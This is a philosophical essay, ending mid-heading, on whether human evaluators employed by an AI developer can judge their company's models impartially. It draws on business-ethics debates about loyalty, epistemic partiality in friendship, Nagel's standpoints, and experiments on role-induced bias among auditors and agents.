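Business ethicists have a long-running dispute about whether employees owe their companies loyalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject defines loyalty, roughly, as a disposition to stick with an association one values for its own sake and to protect its interests even at some cost. Ronald Duska denies that a company can be a proper object of loyalty. Corvino (2002), in *Loyalty in business?*, traces his conclusion to two premises:

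1. Loyalty is appropriate only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice without expectation of reward.
2. The relationship between employee and company does not demand such sacrifice.

According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Duska thinks employees who expose their company's wrongdoing face no conflict of loyalty, only a conflict between what they owe society and what they owe themselves, since they may suffer reprisals. If he is right, the reference evaluator's loyalty to the developer would likewise have no moral weight.

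Corvino replies that Duska's phrase about self-sacrifice can be read narrowly or broadly, and that one of the premises is false either way. If the phrase covers only relationships such as parenthood, where people give up a great deal without reward, it excludes sports teams, yet loyalty to a team seems appropriate. If it covers any relationship in which people sometimes make sacrifices without keeping track of what they get back, many jobs qualify. This defeats Duska's argument but does not show that anyone owes an employer loyalty.

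Loyalty may still be good for the employee. Elegido (2013), in *Does It Make Sense to Be a Loyal Employee?*, argues that it makes people more trustworthy, and so more valuable at work, and helps them form authentic relationships elsewhere. But it also has risks. A study by Matthew Stanley, Christopher Neck and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, described in ASU News' *The downside to employee loyalty* (2026), found that people were more likely to consider unpaid overtime and skipped breaks morally acceptable when they saw them as acts of dedication. The study suggests that appeals to loyalty can make people judge an employer's conduct more leniently, though it was about fairness to workers, not how people weigh evidence.

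Even the defenders of loyalty do not think it requires silence about a company's faults. Corvino agrees with Duska that loyalty does not conflict with a duty to blow the whistle, and the philosopher Robert Larmer argued in 1992 that the two are entirely compatible. Ewin's *Corporate Loyalty* (1993) helps explain why. He thinks loyalty always involves setting good judgement aside to some extent, so he does not count it as a virtue. Its effects depend on what a person is loyal to and why. Someone loyal because the company does excellent work will want its mistakes found and corrected, while someone loyal because the job brings prestige will care more about the product's reputation and be inclined to cover up its faults. Personal gratitude to a manager can also lead to cover-ups. A developer known for taking safety seriously could attract all these kinds of loyalty, and they might be hard to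 tell apart until an evaluation produced an embarrassing result.

Ewin's example of good loyalty is a Procter & Gamble executive who goes red in the face insisting to a business class that the company makes the best toilet paper on the market. Ewin approves because the executive's loyalty rests on pride in the product, though he admits he is setting aside a lot by ignoring the possibility of self-deception. The executive's attitude may do no harm in a manager, but it would make the executive a poor choice to test whether the toilet paper really is the best.

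### Partial concern and partial belief

Partial concern means caring more about how some people fare than about how others do. Partial belief, or epistemic partiality, means weighing evidence more favourably for those one has ties to. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. A doctor may care more about her son than about any patient and still read his scan correctly. An evaluator with no affection for the employer may still interpret results as the company does, because he learned there what a normal result looks like. Partial concern makes a verdict less reliable only if it affects how the evaluator gathers, reads or reports the evidence.

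*The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (Warman, 2019) describes partial belief between friends. People look for evidence that reflects well on their friends, avoid evidence that doesn't, and demand more evidence to believe something bad about a friend than something good.

In testing, either habit can pass for good practice. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that each run of a noisy test has an even chance of coming out "crossed". An evaluator who reports the first run will report "crossed" half the time. Another evaluator thinks alarming results need confirmation, so they repeat the test whenever it comes out "crossed" and report the second run. They will report "crossed" only a quarter of the time, without falsifying anything. Repeating the test after reassuring results as well would remove the bias.

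### The argument from friendship

Most people would call this a failing in an evaluator. Keller and the philosopher Sarah Stroud argue that a similar bias can be part of being a good friend. Soter illustrates this in *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* (2025) with Mateo, who hears that his best friend Shelby may have cheated in her statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, where there is now a smudge of ink. She did much better than in her earlier exams, and she has cheated once before and lied about it. The evidence suggests that she probably cheated, but Mateo feels he owes it to her to believe she didn't.

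Mason (2023), in *Epistemic Partialism*, reviews the arguments on both sides. Stroud's main one can be set out in six steps:

1. Friendship rests partly on esteem for the friend's character.
2. Good friends want the friendship to last, so they have reason to keep up that esteem.
3. Unflattering evidence about a friend will sometimes appear, and a neutral reading of it would lower the esteem.
4. A good friend will therefore tend to read such evidence more favourably than they would for a stranger.
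5. Ordinary standards of rational belief forbid this, because friendship with Shelby is not evidence that she is innocent.
6. So nobody can always meet the highest standards of both friendship and rational belief.

Stroud also supports the fourth step by arguing that people expect their friends to defend them in public, and that a friend who did this while privately believing the worst would seem insincere. Keller instead bases his argument on the support and encouragement people get from friends, which comes partly from knowing that their friends really do think well of them. One of his examples is a belief about how good a friend's poetry is, so the argument covers people's work as well as their character.

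Both philosophers claim that friendship can require partial belief, though neither claims that such belief is rational by the usual standards. Soter cites studies in which participants said that a close friend should view someone's wrongdoing more optimistically than an acquaintance should, and more optimistically than the participants thought the evidence allowed. The intuition is evidently not limited to philosophers, though it could still be mistaken.

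Critics object that friendship is the wrong kind of reason for a belief. Mateo cannot decide to believe Shelby is innocent because she needs him to, any more than he can decide to believe it is raining. Stroud and Keller can answer that friendship calls for a general habit of thinking well of one's friends, and people can cultivate habits. But Mateo could not easily switch off such a habit when Shelby was struggling and needed somebody to notice, or when she wanted honest advice. Other critics think hope and trust can do what Stroud and Keller want belief to do. Mason argues that friendship involves getting to know the other person as they really are, which a flattering picture prevents.

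I find these objections fairly persuasive against the claim that friendship requires partial belief.

They are much weaker against the claim that friends do form beliefs in this way. Kawall (2013), in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, describes good friends as looking for favourable interpretations that an impartial observer would be unlikely to adopt. What friends actually do matters more for evaluation than what friendship requires. If Stroud and Keller are also right about what friendship requires, hiring decent and loyal people would not solve the problem, because the qualities that make someone a good friend would make them a worse judge of their friends' work.

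### Colleagues and companies

An evaluator judges a model rather than a person, but may see the people who built it every day. If those people are the evaluator's friends, the argument applies to their model much as it does to a friend's poetry. The argument is weaker for people who are only colleagues, because they can work together for years without thinking highly of each other's work and so have less need to keep a high opinion of it. They also should not expect an evaluator to defend their model, since the evaluator's job is to find its faults.

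The first step of Stroud's argument has a fairly close parallel in Ewin's executive, whose loyalty to a company rests on esteem for its standards. The executive may want to preserve that esteem, and Ewin warns that long-standing loyalty can blind people to changes in the thing they are loyal to. But Keller's reasons don't apply to companies, because a company cannot feel encouraged. A person who is loyal to a company's standards also has a reason to check whether it still meets them. The argument therefore doesn't establish a duty to think well of an employer, but it does identify a motive for doing so, since few people want to conclude that they have spent years working for a careless company.

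Even if friendship requires favourable beliefs, a friend need not be the judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that biases that are appropriate between friends can be deeply inappropriate in hiring or sentencing. Perhaps Mateo owes it to Shelby to believe she is innocent. The university still shouldn't put him on the panel that hears her case, and he could agree with that without being a worse friend.

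Some philosophers seek a compromise, arguing that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable belief and that people may let friendship decide between them. Kawall similarly allows a "modest epistemic bias" that stops short of irrationality. This could easily apply to AI evaluation. If estimates varied as widely as METR's did for Anthropic, a loyal evaluator might choose a low figure without believing anything unreasonable. Such a bias may be harmless in a single belief about a friend. But if an evaluator chooses the favourable end of the range in every close case, the verdicts as a whole will lean toward the developer, even though each one is defensible.

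Soter proposes that friendship gives people reasons for "acceptance" rather than belief. Mateo would still believe that Shelby probably cheated, but would limit how far this belief guided his reasoning and behaviour, much as people regulate an emotion they cannot switch off. This would spare him from believing something irrational, but the same approach would not make an evaluator's verdict more reliable. Writing a verdict is a kind of behaviour, so the public would read what the evaluator had accepted for the company's sake rather than what the evaluator believed.

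### Backing a developer for everyone's sake

An evaluator might also favour a developer without having any special attachment to the company or its staff. The evaluator in the reference case might think, for example, that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, that this developer is more careful than its rivals, and that its success would therefore be best for everyone.

Impartial reasons can lead someone to favour one party over another. In 1793 the philosopher William Godwin imagined a fire in which a rescuer could save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings would benefit thousands of people, or a chambermaid. He thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's own wife or mother. Godwin counts everybody's interests equally, though many people find his conclusion monstrous.

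Gert defines impartiality relative to a group. An evaluator may be impartial with regard to humanity, because they do not mind who in particular benefits from safe AI, but partial with regard to AI developers if their conduct depends on which developer gains. The evaluator can therefore sincerely claim to be impartial while a rival company justifiably complains of bias.

An evaluator's impartial aim can affect the verdict by changing how bad each kind of error seems. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a model has crossed a threshold, a false alarm would do harm *F*, and missing a real danger would do harm *M*. An evaluator who wants to minimise the expected harm will report "crossed" when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. An evaluator who believes in the developer's mission may think that a false alarm would let a reckless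 rival get ahead, and that a missed danger would matter less because the company would soon catch it. If a false alarm seems three times as bad as a missed danger, the cut-off rises to 75%. At a probability of 60%, this evaluator will report "not crossed" while a colleague who considers the errors equally bad reports "crossed", even though they agree about the evidence.

So far only the evaluator's standard for reporting its beliefs is partial. But the same worry about false alarms also gives the evaluator a reason to check alarming results more thoroughly than reassuring ones, which can lower its estimate of *p*. The bias can then reinforce itself, because the evaluator supports the developer on the grounds that the developer seems careful, and part of the evidence for this is a record of reassuring evaluations, some of which the evaluator wrote.

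This kind of bias may be harder to notice than favouritism toward a friend. Axtell, in *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, observes that people typically do not see their parochial attitudes as biases they are to blame for, and that people often do bad things in the name of the greater good. An evaluator may feel guilty about softening a report to protect a friend, but has less reason to if they think the report protects humanity.

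One defence of such evaluators is that a shared mission is a good basis for loyalty. *Clearing Up the Egoist Difficulty with Loyalty* (2006) argues that few things can be more ethical than loyalty to shared values. Someone who really wants AI to be safe also has a strong reason to find out if a model is dangerous, just as Ewin's loyal employee wants the company's mistakes corrected. This argument is convincing for large and obvious dangers, but less so for close results, where the evaluator can easily dismiss a small difference as unimportant. Ewin also doubts that anybody can be loyal to humanity as a whole, because loyalty is always to one group rather than another. If he is right, loyalty to the mission may in practice become loyalty to the developer. One way to check for this is to ask whether the evaluator would be equally happy if a rival achieved the same aim.

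Defenders can also point out that outsiders have commitments too. An evaluator who thinks the developer's success would be a disaster has the same reasons to slant the verdict, but in the opposite direction. Excluding only the people who believe in the company would be unfair, but that does not make either evaluator more reliable.

The evaluator's confidence in the developer may also be justified. Insiders have seen how the company works, and may notice real strengths that others miss. Mason notes a similar suggestion about people by the philosopher Troy Jollimore, that looking at them with love can reveal valuable qualities others overlook. But readers may mistake this confidence for a test result. Suppose the evaluator was already 80% sure that the model was below the threshold, and the test is completely uninformative. The evaluator can honestly report an 80% chance that the model is below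 it. A reader who started at 50% and takes that figure as the test result will become much more confident, although the test provided no evidence. Reporting the test evidence separately from the evaluator's overall opinion would help.

The most practical answer is to adopt a strict rule before seeing the results. Hooker points out that impartial principles can justify having people follow rules instead of judging each case by its consequences. An evaluator who believes in the developer's mission could agree in advance to report any estimate above a certain figure as "crossed", however they think this will affect the company. They could follow this rule without knowing whether their own motives were pure. But the rule would also have to specify how to calculate the estimate, because the evaluator could otherwise decide the verdict by choosing between methods that give different estimates.

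## Nagel on the personal and impersonal standpoints

An evaluator who commits to a strict rule before seeing the results is trying to keep some of their own motives out of the verdict. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel has written about this kind of inner conflict for much of his career. His book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) starts from the fact that people can think about the world from "nowhere in particular", although each is a particular person with a personal view of it. *Equality and Partiality* (1991) applies the idea to politics. His earlier essay *Ruthlessness in Public Life* (1978) is instead about how an official role changes what its holder may do.

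### The two standpoints

From the personal standpoint, what matters to someone depends on their own interests, relationships and commitments. From the impersonal standpoint, the same person sees that other people's projects are just as important and that no life matters more than any other. In *Mind the gap*, G. A. Cohen describes these as points of view that people cannot avoid occupying. A mother who puts her daughter first still knows that other children matter as much to their own parents.

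People reach the impersonal standpoint by stages. *The Limits of Objectivity* (Nagel, 1979), lectures that anticipated parts of the 1986 book, explains objectivity as a method of understanding. Someone steps back from their view of a thing and forms a new view that includes both the thing and their original view of it. They can then treat the original view as an appearance, which the new one may confirm or correct, and they can repeat the process. Physics developed this way. People realised that objects cause their perceptions, then that objects have properties that do not depend on anyone perceiving them, and finally tried to describe those properties without mentioning how anything looks, feels or smells. But Nagel thinks that a more detached view does not always make some parts of reality, such as conscious experience, easier to understand.

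He applies the same method to reasons for acting. A reason is agent-neutral if one can state it in general terms without referring to the person who has it, and agent-relative otherwise. If a stranger has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, whatever their values. A stranger who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a strong reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care. They can understand the ambition without sharing it, so Nagel considers both kinds of reason objective. By the same argument, an employee's wish to see their company do well can be a good reason for the employee even if it is no reason for anyone else.

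In Nagel's view, there would be no morality without the impersonal standpoint, only individual perspectives that clash, compromise and sometimes agree. Anyone who rejected it would also have to believe odd things about their own life, such as that they had a reason to take aspirin for a headache but that there was no reason for them to have any.

Giving up the personal standpoint would mean giving up most human ambitions, since few of them matter much to the world at large. It would also mean losing the sense that it matters what one does oneself. Nagel illustrates this with a car accident on a lonely winter road. The driver runs to an isolated house to borrow a car for the badly injured passengers, but the frightened owner locks herself in the bathroom, leaving her small grandchild outside. The driver could make her say where the keys are by twisting the child's arm. This would lead to a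 better outcome, because the child's pain is minor compared with the passengers' injuries, yet most people feel a strong reason not to do it. Nagel argues that this is because the driver would be aiming at the child's pain, and would have to twist harder if it didn't hurt.

According to Sedivy's *Nagel* (2009), Nagel concludes that every choice is really two choices, one between actions and one between states of the world. These choices can conflict, and Nagel doubts that people can ever fully reconcile them. So besides being a source of favouritism, the personal standpoint gives people a reason not to hurt or deceive others, even when doing so would bring about some greater good.

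### Principles that people with both standpoints could accept

According to Sedivy, Nagel asks what everyone could agree to do, given that people have both personal and impersonal motives. He therefore does not look for principles that would suit perfectly impartial people. He takes this approach from Immanuel Kant. It considers each person's point of view separately, whereas asking what would be best overall adds them all together.

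Daniel Cohen's (1993) review of Nagel's *Equality and Partiality*, published under the same title, sets out the resulting test for political systems. A system is legitimate if nobody could reasonably reject its principles. People could reasonably reject them if the system gave their interests too little weight or demanded too much of them for the benefit of others.

Nagel is not confident that any principles can pass this test in the world as it is. Sedivy quotes his suspicion that any standard of individual conduct will be either too demanding for the people who must follow it or not demanding enough to satisfy impartial concern. Great inequality makes agreement especially hard. People may reasonably let each other compete for the last éclair, but in a very unequal society their conflicts are more like a struggle for the last life jacket.

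### How a public role changes what people may do

In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel is puzzled by the later careers of American officials he blames for the worst policies of the Vietnam war. Robert McNamara had become president of the World Bank, and McGeorge Bundy president of the Ford Foundation. Spiro Agnew, the vice-president who resigned in a corruption scandal, would never get such a job. Nagel thinks the public has made a kind of bargain with its officials. As long as officials do not use their positions to enrich themselves, people hesitate to hold them personally responsible for what they do in office, even if it is far worse than taking bribes.

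Nagel rejects this bargain but accepts that roles change people's obligations. They do so partly because anyone who takes a public role commits to serving a particular function, and often a particular group. A judge, for example, must ignore many considerations that would matter to a private person. But these commitments have limits. A contract with the Mafia cannot create a duty to kill indebted gamblers, and people cannot bind themselves to serve even their own children with complete disregard for everyone else.

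Obligations of this kind do not explain why public roles demand more concern for results and stricter impartiality than private life does. In Nagel's example, someone who earns $2,000 a year commits robbery by taking a wallet at gunpoint from someone who earns $100,000, but a government may use the threat of force to take part of the richer person's salary and give it to the poorer one. He thinks the difference lies in the nature of institutions, which serve large numbers of people, usually have a monopoly on certain kinds of power, and have no private lives that would require room for personal attachments. Officials therefore have no right to favour their friends among the people they deal with, although the same favouritism might be acceptable in private life.

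Public roles also differ from each other. Legislators may focus on good results partly because courts limit the means they can use, while judges decide on much narrower grounds. Nagel warns that people who look only at their own role tend to forget the larger structure that makes it legitimate, and may then conclude that only their instructions restrict them.

The official remains a person who chooses what to do. If the role requires a serious wrong, such as a judicial murder, the official must refuse and, if possible, resist. Nagel accepts that part of the blame sometimes falls on a bad institution, but this excuse becomes less plausible the more power and independence the official has.

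### How the two distinctions relate

The personal and impersonal standpoints are two ways in which any individual can look at a situation. Private and public morality are sets of requirements that apply to people in different positions. Each kind of morality has to deal with both standpoints, as some of Nagel's and other examples illustrate:

| | Personal standpoint | Impersonal standpoint |
|---|---|---|
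| Private life | A pianist wants to practise | The pianist gives a painkiller to a stranger who is in worse pain |
| Public role | An official enjoys having power, or wants to help a friend | The official treats all citizens equally |

Nagel thinks public and private morality come from the same general moral principles, but that impersonal considerations count for more when people assess institutions, so public morality is not just private morality on a larger scale. A public role therefore changes the balance between the personal and impersonal standpoints without removing either. For example, a judge still has friends, just as a private citizen still has duties to strangers.

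### The division of moral labour

If everyone had to give equal weight to all human interests in every decision, people would have little time for personal pursuits such as playing the piano. Nagel proposes a division of moral labour, in which institutions take on much of the responsibility for impartiality so that individuals can give priority to their own lives. In his 1979 lectures, he describes well-designed institutions as a "moral buffer" that protects personal life and impersonal demands from each other. For example, someone who pays taxes toward other people's health care can spend some of what remains on piano lessons without asking each time whether a stranger needs the money more.

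This division also exists within each person. Sedivy explains that Nagel wants institutions to separate people's public roles, such as voter, taxpayer or judge, from their private ones. People would act on impartial motives in their public roles and be freer to follow personal motives elsewhere. Nagel hopes this separation would gradually change the motives themselves, but worries that it would not change them enough.

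One objection is that the arrangement excuses people too easily. Murphy (1998) argues in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* that the same fundamental principles apply to institutions and to individual conduct. An institution may be the most efficient way to meet a moral demand, but the demand still falls on people. On this view, someone who sees an institution failing cannot simply leave justice to it. In the symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler defends the division as a strategy for accommodating different values and denies that it is an excuse for economic self-interest. This answers the charge of selfishness but does not really settle what people should do when the institution fails.

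Institutions also depend on the people whose burdens they are supposed to lighten. Daniel Cohen calls this a crucial problem for Nagel, who himself complains that democratic politics encourages citizens to use public institutions for private ends. The division can greatly reduce how much impartiality individuals need, but some must still have enough to keep the institutions impartial.

### Applying the account to the salaried evaluator

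Nagel wrote these works long before companies were evaluating advanced AI systems, so applying them to the reference case extends his account beyond the views he stated.

Nagel's account of public roles may not cover a private company. The essay is mainly about states, though a footnote extends it "in some degree" to universities, political parties, charities and revolutionary movements. A company is plainly allowed to favour its own interests in many decisions where a court is not. But several of Nagel's reasons for stricter impartiality apply to a developer's evaluations. The developer often controls access to the model and to most of the evidence, which gives it something like a monopoly. Like a state, it also has power but no personal life. Nagel treats this as relevant in another footnote, where he doubts that a giant with immense power over millions of ordinary people would have to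 act mainly on impersonal grounds, because the giant would presumably have a personal life too.

Once the developer publishes the evaluator's verdict for outsiders to rely on, the evaluator performs a public function inside a private association. The evaluator may still owe the company confidentiality and hard work, but has no duty to mislead the public, just as the Mafia contract creates no duty to kill.

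The evaluator's role requires reaching the verdict from the impersonal standpoint. Affection for the model's builders may be a good reason to stay at the company or help a struggling colleague, but it is no reason to report "not crossed". Nagel's test of reasonable rejection supports this distinction. People who rely on evaluations could reasonably reject a rule that let evaluators favour their employers in close cases, and evaluators could reasonably reject a rule against having any friends or loyalties at work. A rule that allows these loyalties but keeps them out of the verdict is much harder to reject, provided people can follow it.

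The other feature of public roles is their greater concern for results, which an evaluator who backs the developer for everyone's sake might cite to justify shading a close verdict. But an evaluator's job is more like a judge's than a legislator's. Judges decide on narrow grounds partly because the whole system works better when they do, and an evaluator's findings are useful for similar reasons. Whoever decides about release can consider what would be best for the world, but needs an accurate report to do so. The arm-twisting case gives a further reason against shading the verdict, since an evaluator who does so intends other people to believe something false, even if the ultimate aim is to protect them.

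The developer can supply some of the necessary impartiality through procedures, such as fixing its rules in advance and having someone without ties to the model's builders check the work. The evaluator could then be fond of colleagues without constantly worrying about their own motives. But no procedure covers every ambiguous result, and when the evaluator has to interpret one, the company's impartiality depends on the evaluator's. Evaluators therefore cannot leave impartiality to others in the way that a product manager perhaps can leave it to them.

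Relying entirely on the evaluator's character would also be a mistake. In Nagel's account, a legislature's freedom to pursue results is legitimate partly because courts can restrain it. A developer that writes its own thresholds, employs the people who apply them and can change either has no comparable restraint unless somebody outside provides it. Both the evaluator and the developer therefore have to ensure impartiality, and the developer may need outside help to do so.

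The reference case also resembles the bargain that Nagel criticises. The terms of the evaluator's job make a slanted verdict harder to excuse, but people could easily assume the verdict is clean because the evaluator has no shares, just as they once judged officials mainly by whether they took bribes. Someone who might lose their income for reporting bad news can at least plead pressure from the institution. An evaluator whose job is secure whatever the verdict is more independent, and so has a weaker excuse. A junior team member who only runs the tests would still be less responsible than the person who chooses how to interpret the results.

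### Objections and replies

In his 1997 lecture *The ethical credentials of partiality*, the philosopher John Cottingham denies that people can discover everyone's equal importance by looking at life impersonally. He thinks people learn what is valuable through their own commitments, and that their grasp of value weakens as they move away from those commitments. His example is Gerard, a talentless football hooligan who spends his evenings drinking and kicking people's heads in. Gerard's death would be bad for him, and perhaps for relatives who have nobody else, but Cottingham sees no reason why a detached spectator should think Gerard's life matters as much as a brilliant scientist's. He calls it a "conjuring trick" to derive the equal worth of all human beings from detachment alone.

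Nagel can reply that people reach the impersonal standpoint without having to imagine a remote spectator with no concerns. They start with things that already matter to them, such as their own pain, and realise that others feel it too. Gerard's headache is as bad as the scientist's. This argument is convincing for pain but less so for the claim that every life is equally important, and Cottingham may be right that the claim needs other support. Korsgaard suggests a possible source of support, arguing that values are "intersubjective" rather than subjective or objective, and arise from the structure of personal relations.

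The evaluator's duty holds either way, because judging a model fairly does not require a theory of the worth of human lives. Cottingham himself observes that people expect officials to serve the public interest without favouring personal or sectional interests. If Korsgaard is right, the duty could come from the evaluator's relation to the people who rely on the verdict.

Bernard Williams objects that a morality violates people's integrity if it requires them to treat their own deepest projects as no more significant than anybody else's. His main target is consequentialism, the view that people should always do whatever has the best results, but he thinks Kant's ethics has some of the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Peter Railton argues that a sophisticated consequentialist would rarely think in terms of the greatest good and would live much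 like other people. David Brink suggests that moral demands are less threatening if morality is only one of several sources of reasons for acting. Brian Barry distinguishes two levels of impartiality, so that people can impartially accept general rules that let everyone favour their own projects and friends.

Nagel largely shares Williams's concern, which is why he makes room for personal projects. The objection is much weaker against a limited role than against a demand that covers the whole of life. Barry complains that consequentialism demands of everyone, in everything they do, the impartiality that common sense expects only of judges and bureaucrats at work. An evaluator is in a similar position at work, and can quit if the role becomes intolerable. Some of the difficulty remains for an evaluator who has built a life around the company's mission, because reporting a dangerous result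 could feel like betraying that life. This is a reason to be careful about who takes the job, but it does not justify a more favourable verdict.

The most basic objection is that nobody can occupy an impersonal standpoint, because everyone judges from somewhere. Philosophers have had similar trouble with the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge without any bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an observer with no emotions or interests may be too unlike real people to guide them, and that one defined as always judging correctly cannot help anyone who does not already know the right answer.

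Nagel treats objectivity as a matter of degree, so he does not need such an observer. In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of Nagel's 1986 book, Bernard Williams calls objectivity a "style of understanding" and notes that Nagel expects any objective view to be incomplete. An evaluator can start with the impression that an alarming result is probably noise. They can then step back and consider that they learned at this company what noise looks like, and that their friends are hoping for a release. They can step back again and ask how someone at a rival company would read the same data. Each step may expose a mistake, though none takes the evaluator outside every point of view. Nagel also says the objective view will often coexist with the personal one and set a standard for it, without replacing it.

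A person can think they have stepped back when they have not. Nagel warns against mistaking personal tastes and prejudices for "cosmic values". In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, an essay reprinted in 2009, he admits that when liberals ask the state to stay neutral about morality, the result suspiciously often favours what liberals already believe. He is somewhat reassured by the American Civil Liberties Union, which defends the right of Nazis to demonstrate although most of its supporters presumably detest them. Verdicts against the developer would similarly be evidence of an evaluator's good faith, but only if some were in close cases, since even a biased evaluator would probably report an obvious danger.

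It may also be harder to step back than Nagel's method suggests. The philosopher James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that people cannot flourish without committing themselves to particular people, institutions and causes, and that the resulting partiality becomes a part of them that they cannot enter and leave "at will". If he is right, an evaluator might sincerely try to set loyalty aside for the verdict and still fail. Philosophers cannot work out from the idea of a standpoint how often this happens or how large the resulting errors are, because both depend on human psychology.

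## Experiments on affiliation without a financial stake

Watching people at work is a poor way to learn whether they can set a tie aside, because most people choose whom they work for. Someone who thinks a company's models are safe is more likely to take a job there, so a favourable verdict may reflect an opinion the evaluator already held. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, found this kind of sorting among 206 forensic psychologists, who assess people for the courts. The more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases, and the more likely they were to refuse such cases altogether. Experts for the two sides would therefore disagree to some extent even if working for a side did not influence them.

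Experimenters can test whether affiliation biases judgment by deciding at random who works for whom. If the two groups then read the same evidence differently, and the difference is too large to be chance, the affiliation must have caused it. The experimenters don't need to know the right answer to detect this bias. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) points out that when two groups give systematically different answers to the same question, at least one of them must be wrong, though this method alone doesn't reveal which one.

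### Auditors and imaginary clients

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind. The first involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms in the United States, with an average of five years' experience. Each auditor read descriptions of five problems that American accounting rules did not clearly settle. In one, a company pays $200 million for a badly run football team and wants to record more than the whole price as "goodwill", an intangible asset. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The others read that they were working for an outside investor who was considering investing in the company. All then said whether they accepted the company's accounts and what they thought the correct figures were.

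Auditors who worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who worked for the investor. If the role had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time (p = .037). The effect is small, at two extra approvals in every 25 decisions. But the tie was also extremely weak, consisting of a sentence or two about a fictional client who could not pay them. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice.

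The auditors' own figures are less informative because the published statistics are inconsistent. Auditors working for the company gave somewhat more favourable valuations. The paper reports this difference as not significant, with an F value (the difference between groups relative to the variation within them) of 4.07 and a p value of .081. With this number of auditors, an F of 4.07 corresponds to a p of about .046, just under the usual 5% threshold, while a p of .081 would require an F of about 3.1. At least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and the paper gives no way to tell which.

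It is also unclear whether bias made the company's auditors too lenient, the investor's auditors too strict, or both. An investor presumably wants to know the truth about a company, but also has good reason to fear overpaying for it.

### Agents on a fixed fee

A real auditor has both a financial tie to a client and a working relationship with it. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers and put them in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each of them. Everyone received the same information about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and seller each estimated its value, their agents endorsed the estimates or suggested changes, and the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

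The researchers also asked each agent for a private valuation that was as impartial as possible. The client never saw it. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of that figure.

The researchers varied how the agents earned the rest of their money. Some received a fixed $9, some received a payment that depended on how well their client did in the negotiation, and some hoped for up to $10 of future business from the client. In private, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The type of pay did not significantly change this gap, but it did affect the advice clients received. Agents who hoped for future business endorsed their client's estimate without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time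 in the other groups. When they suggested changes, they usually told the client to ask for even more.

This result suggests that a financial incentive was not necessary for the bias. It doesn't establish that money has no effect on private judgement. The experiment had only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could have missed anything but a very large difference.

The third experiment tested this more directly with another 112 people. Every agent received a fixed $9 and could earn extra money only for accuracy. Sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $16.49 million, and buyers' agents at $11.27 million. This gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < .001) and is about as large as the typical spread of opinion within a group. The buyers and sellers could also earn money for accuracy, but unlike their agents they stood to gain from the negotiated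 price. Their private valuations were further apart, at $18.39 million for sellers and $11.01 million for buyers. A financial stake may have added to the effect of taking a side, although the experiment was not designed to compare the buyers and sellers with their agents.

Moore and colleagues expected agents with closer relationships to their clients to be more biased. Some agents never met the client, some sat next to the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting about topics such as home towns and hobbies. Closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their clients leaned toward the client's interests by $1.39 million on average, and the others by $3.52 million, but a difference of this size could fairly easily be chance (p = .11). Even the closest pairs had chatted for only a few minutes, which is a poor substitute for years of friendship with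 colleagues.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to the evaluator in the reference case. The agents were not professionals, and in the third experiment their average age was about 22. There were only 28 on each side. Most importantly, every agent had publicly advised a client before giving a private opinion. Some may have repeated roughly the same figure in private to avoid looking inconsistent, and $3 may not have been enough to change their minds. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent.

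### How much of the bias people notice

After giving their valuations, the agents in the third experiment estimated how much their role had influenced them:

| | Average private valuation | Difference from the experts' $14 million | Effect agents attributed to their role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents | $16.49 million | $2.49 million above | $1.14 million up |
| Buyers' agents | $11.27 million | $2.73 million below | $0.61 million down |

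The agents knew that they were biased and in which direction, but they greatly underestimated the amount. The two groups' average valuations were $5.22 million apart, and the effects they reported add up to $1.75 million. If every agent had corrected for the bias they reported, the averages would have moved to $15.35 million and $11.88 million, leaving two thirds of the gap. In the experiment that varied pay, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by only $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

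These comparisons assume that the agents would have agreed with the experts if they had not been on a side. No neutral group valued the company, so this is uncertain, but the average of the two groups in the third experiment is $13.88 million, very close to the experts' figure. The agents were also overconfident. When offered a chance to double their reward if their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that accurate.

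An evaluator who knows about their own bias can try to correct for it, but this works only if they know roughly how large it is. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence is that a model speeds up research by a factor of 2.06, just over a threshold of two, and the evaluator's tie to the developer lowers their estimate by 0.15, to 1.91. If they correct for a third of the bias, their estimate rises to 1.96, and they still report that the model has not crossed the threshold. They can also sincerely tell readers that they have allowed for their bias, which may give readers more confidence in the verdict than it deserves.

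### Forensic experts and adversarial allegiance

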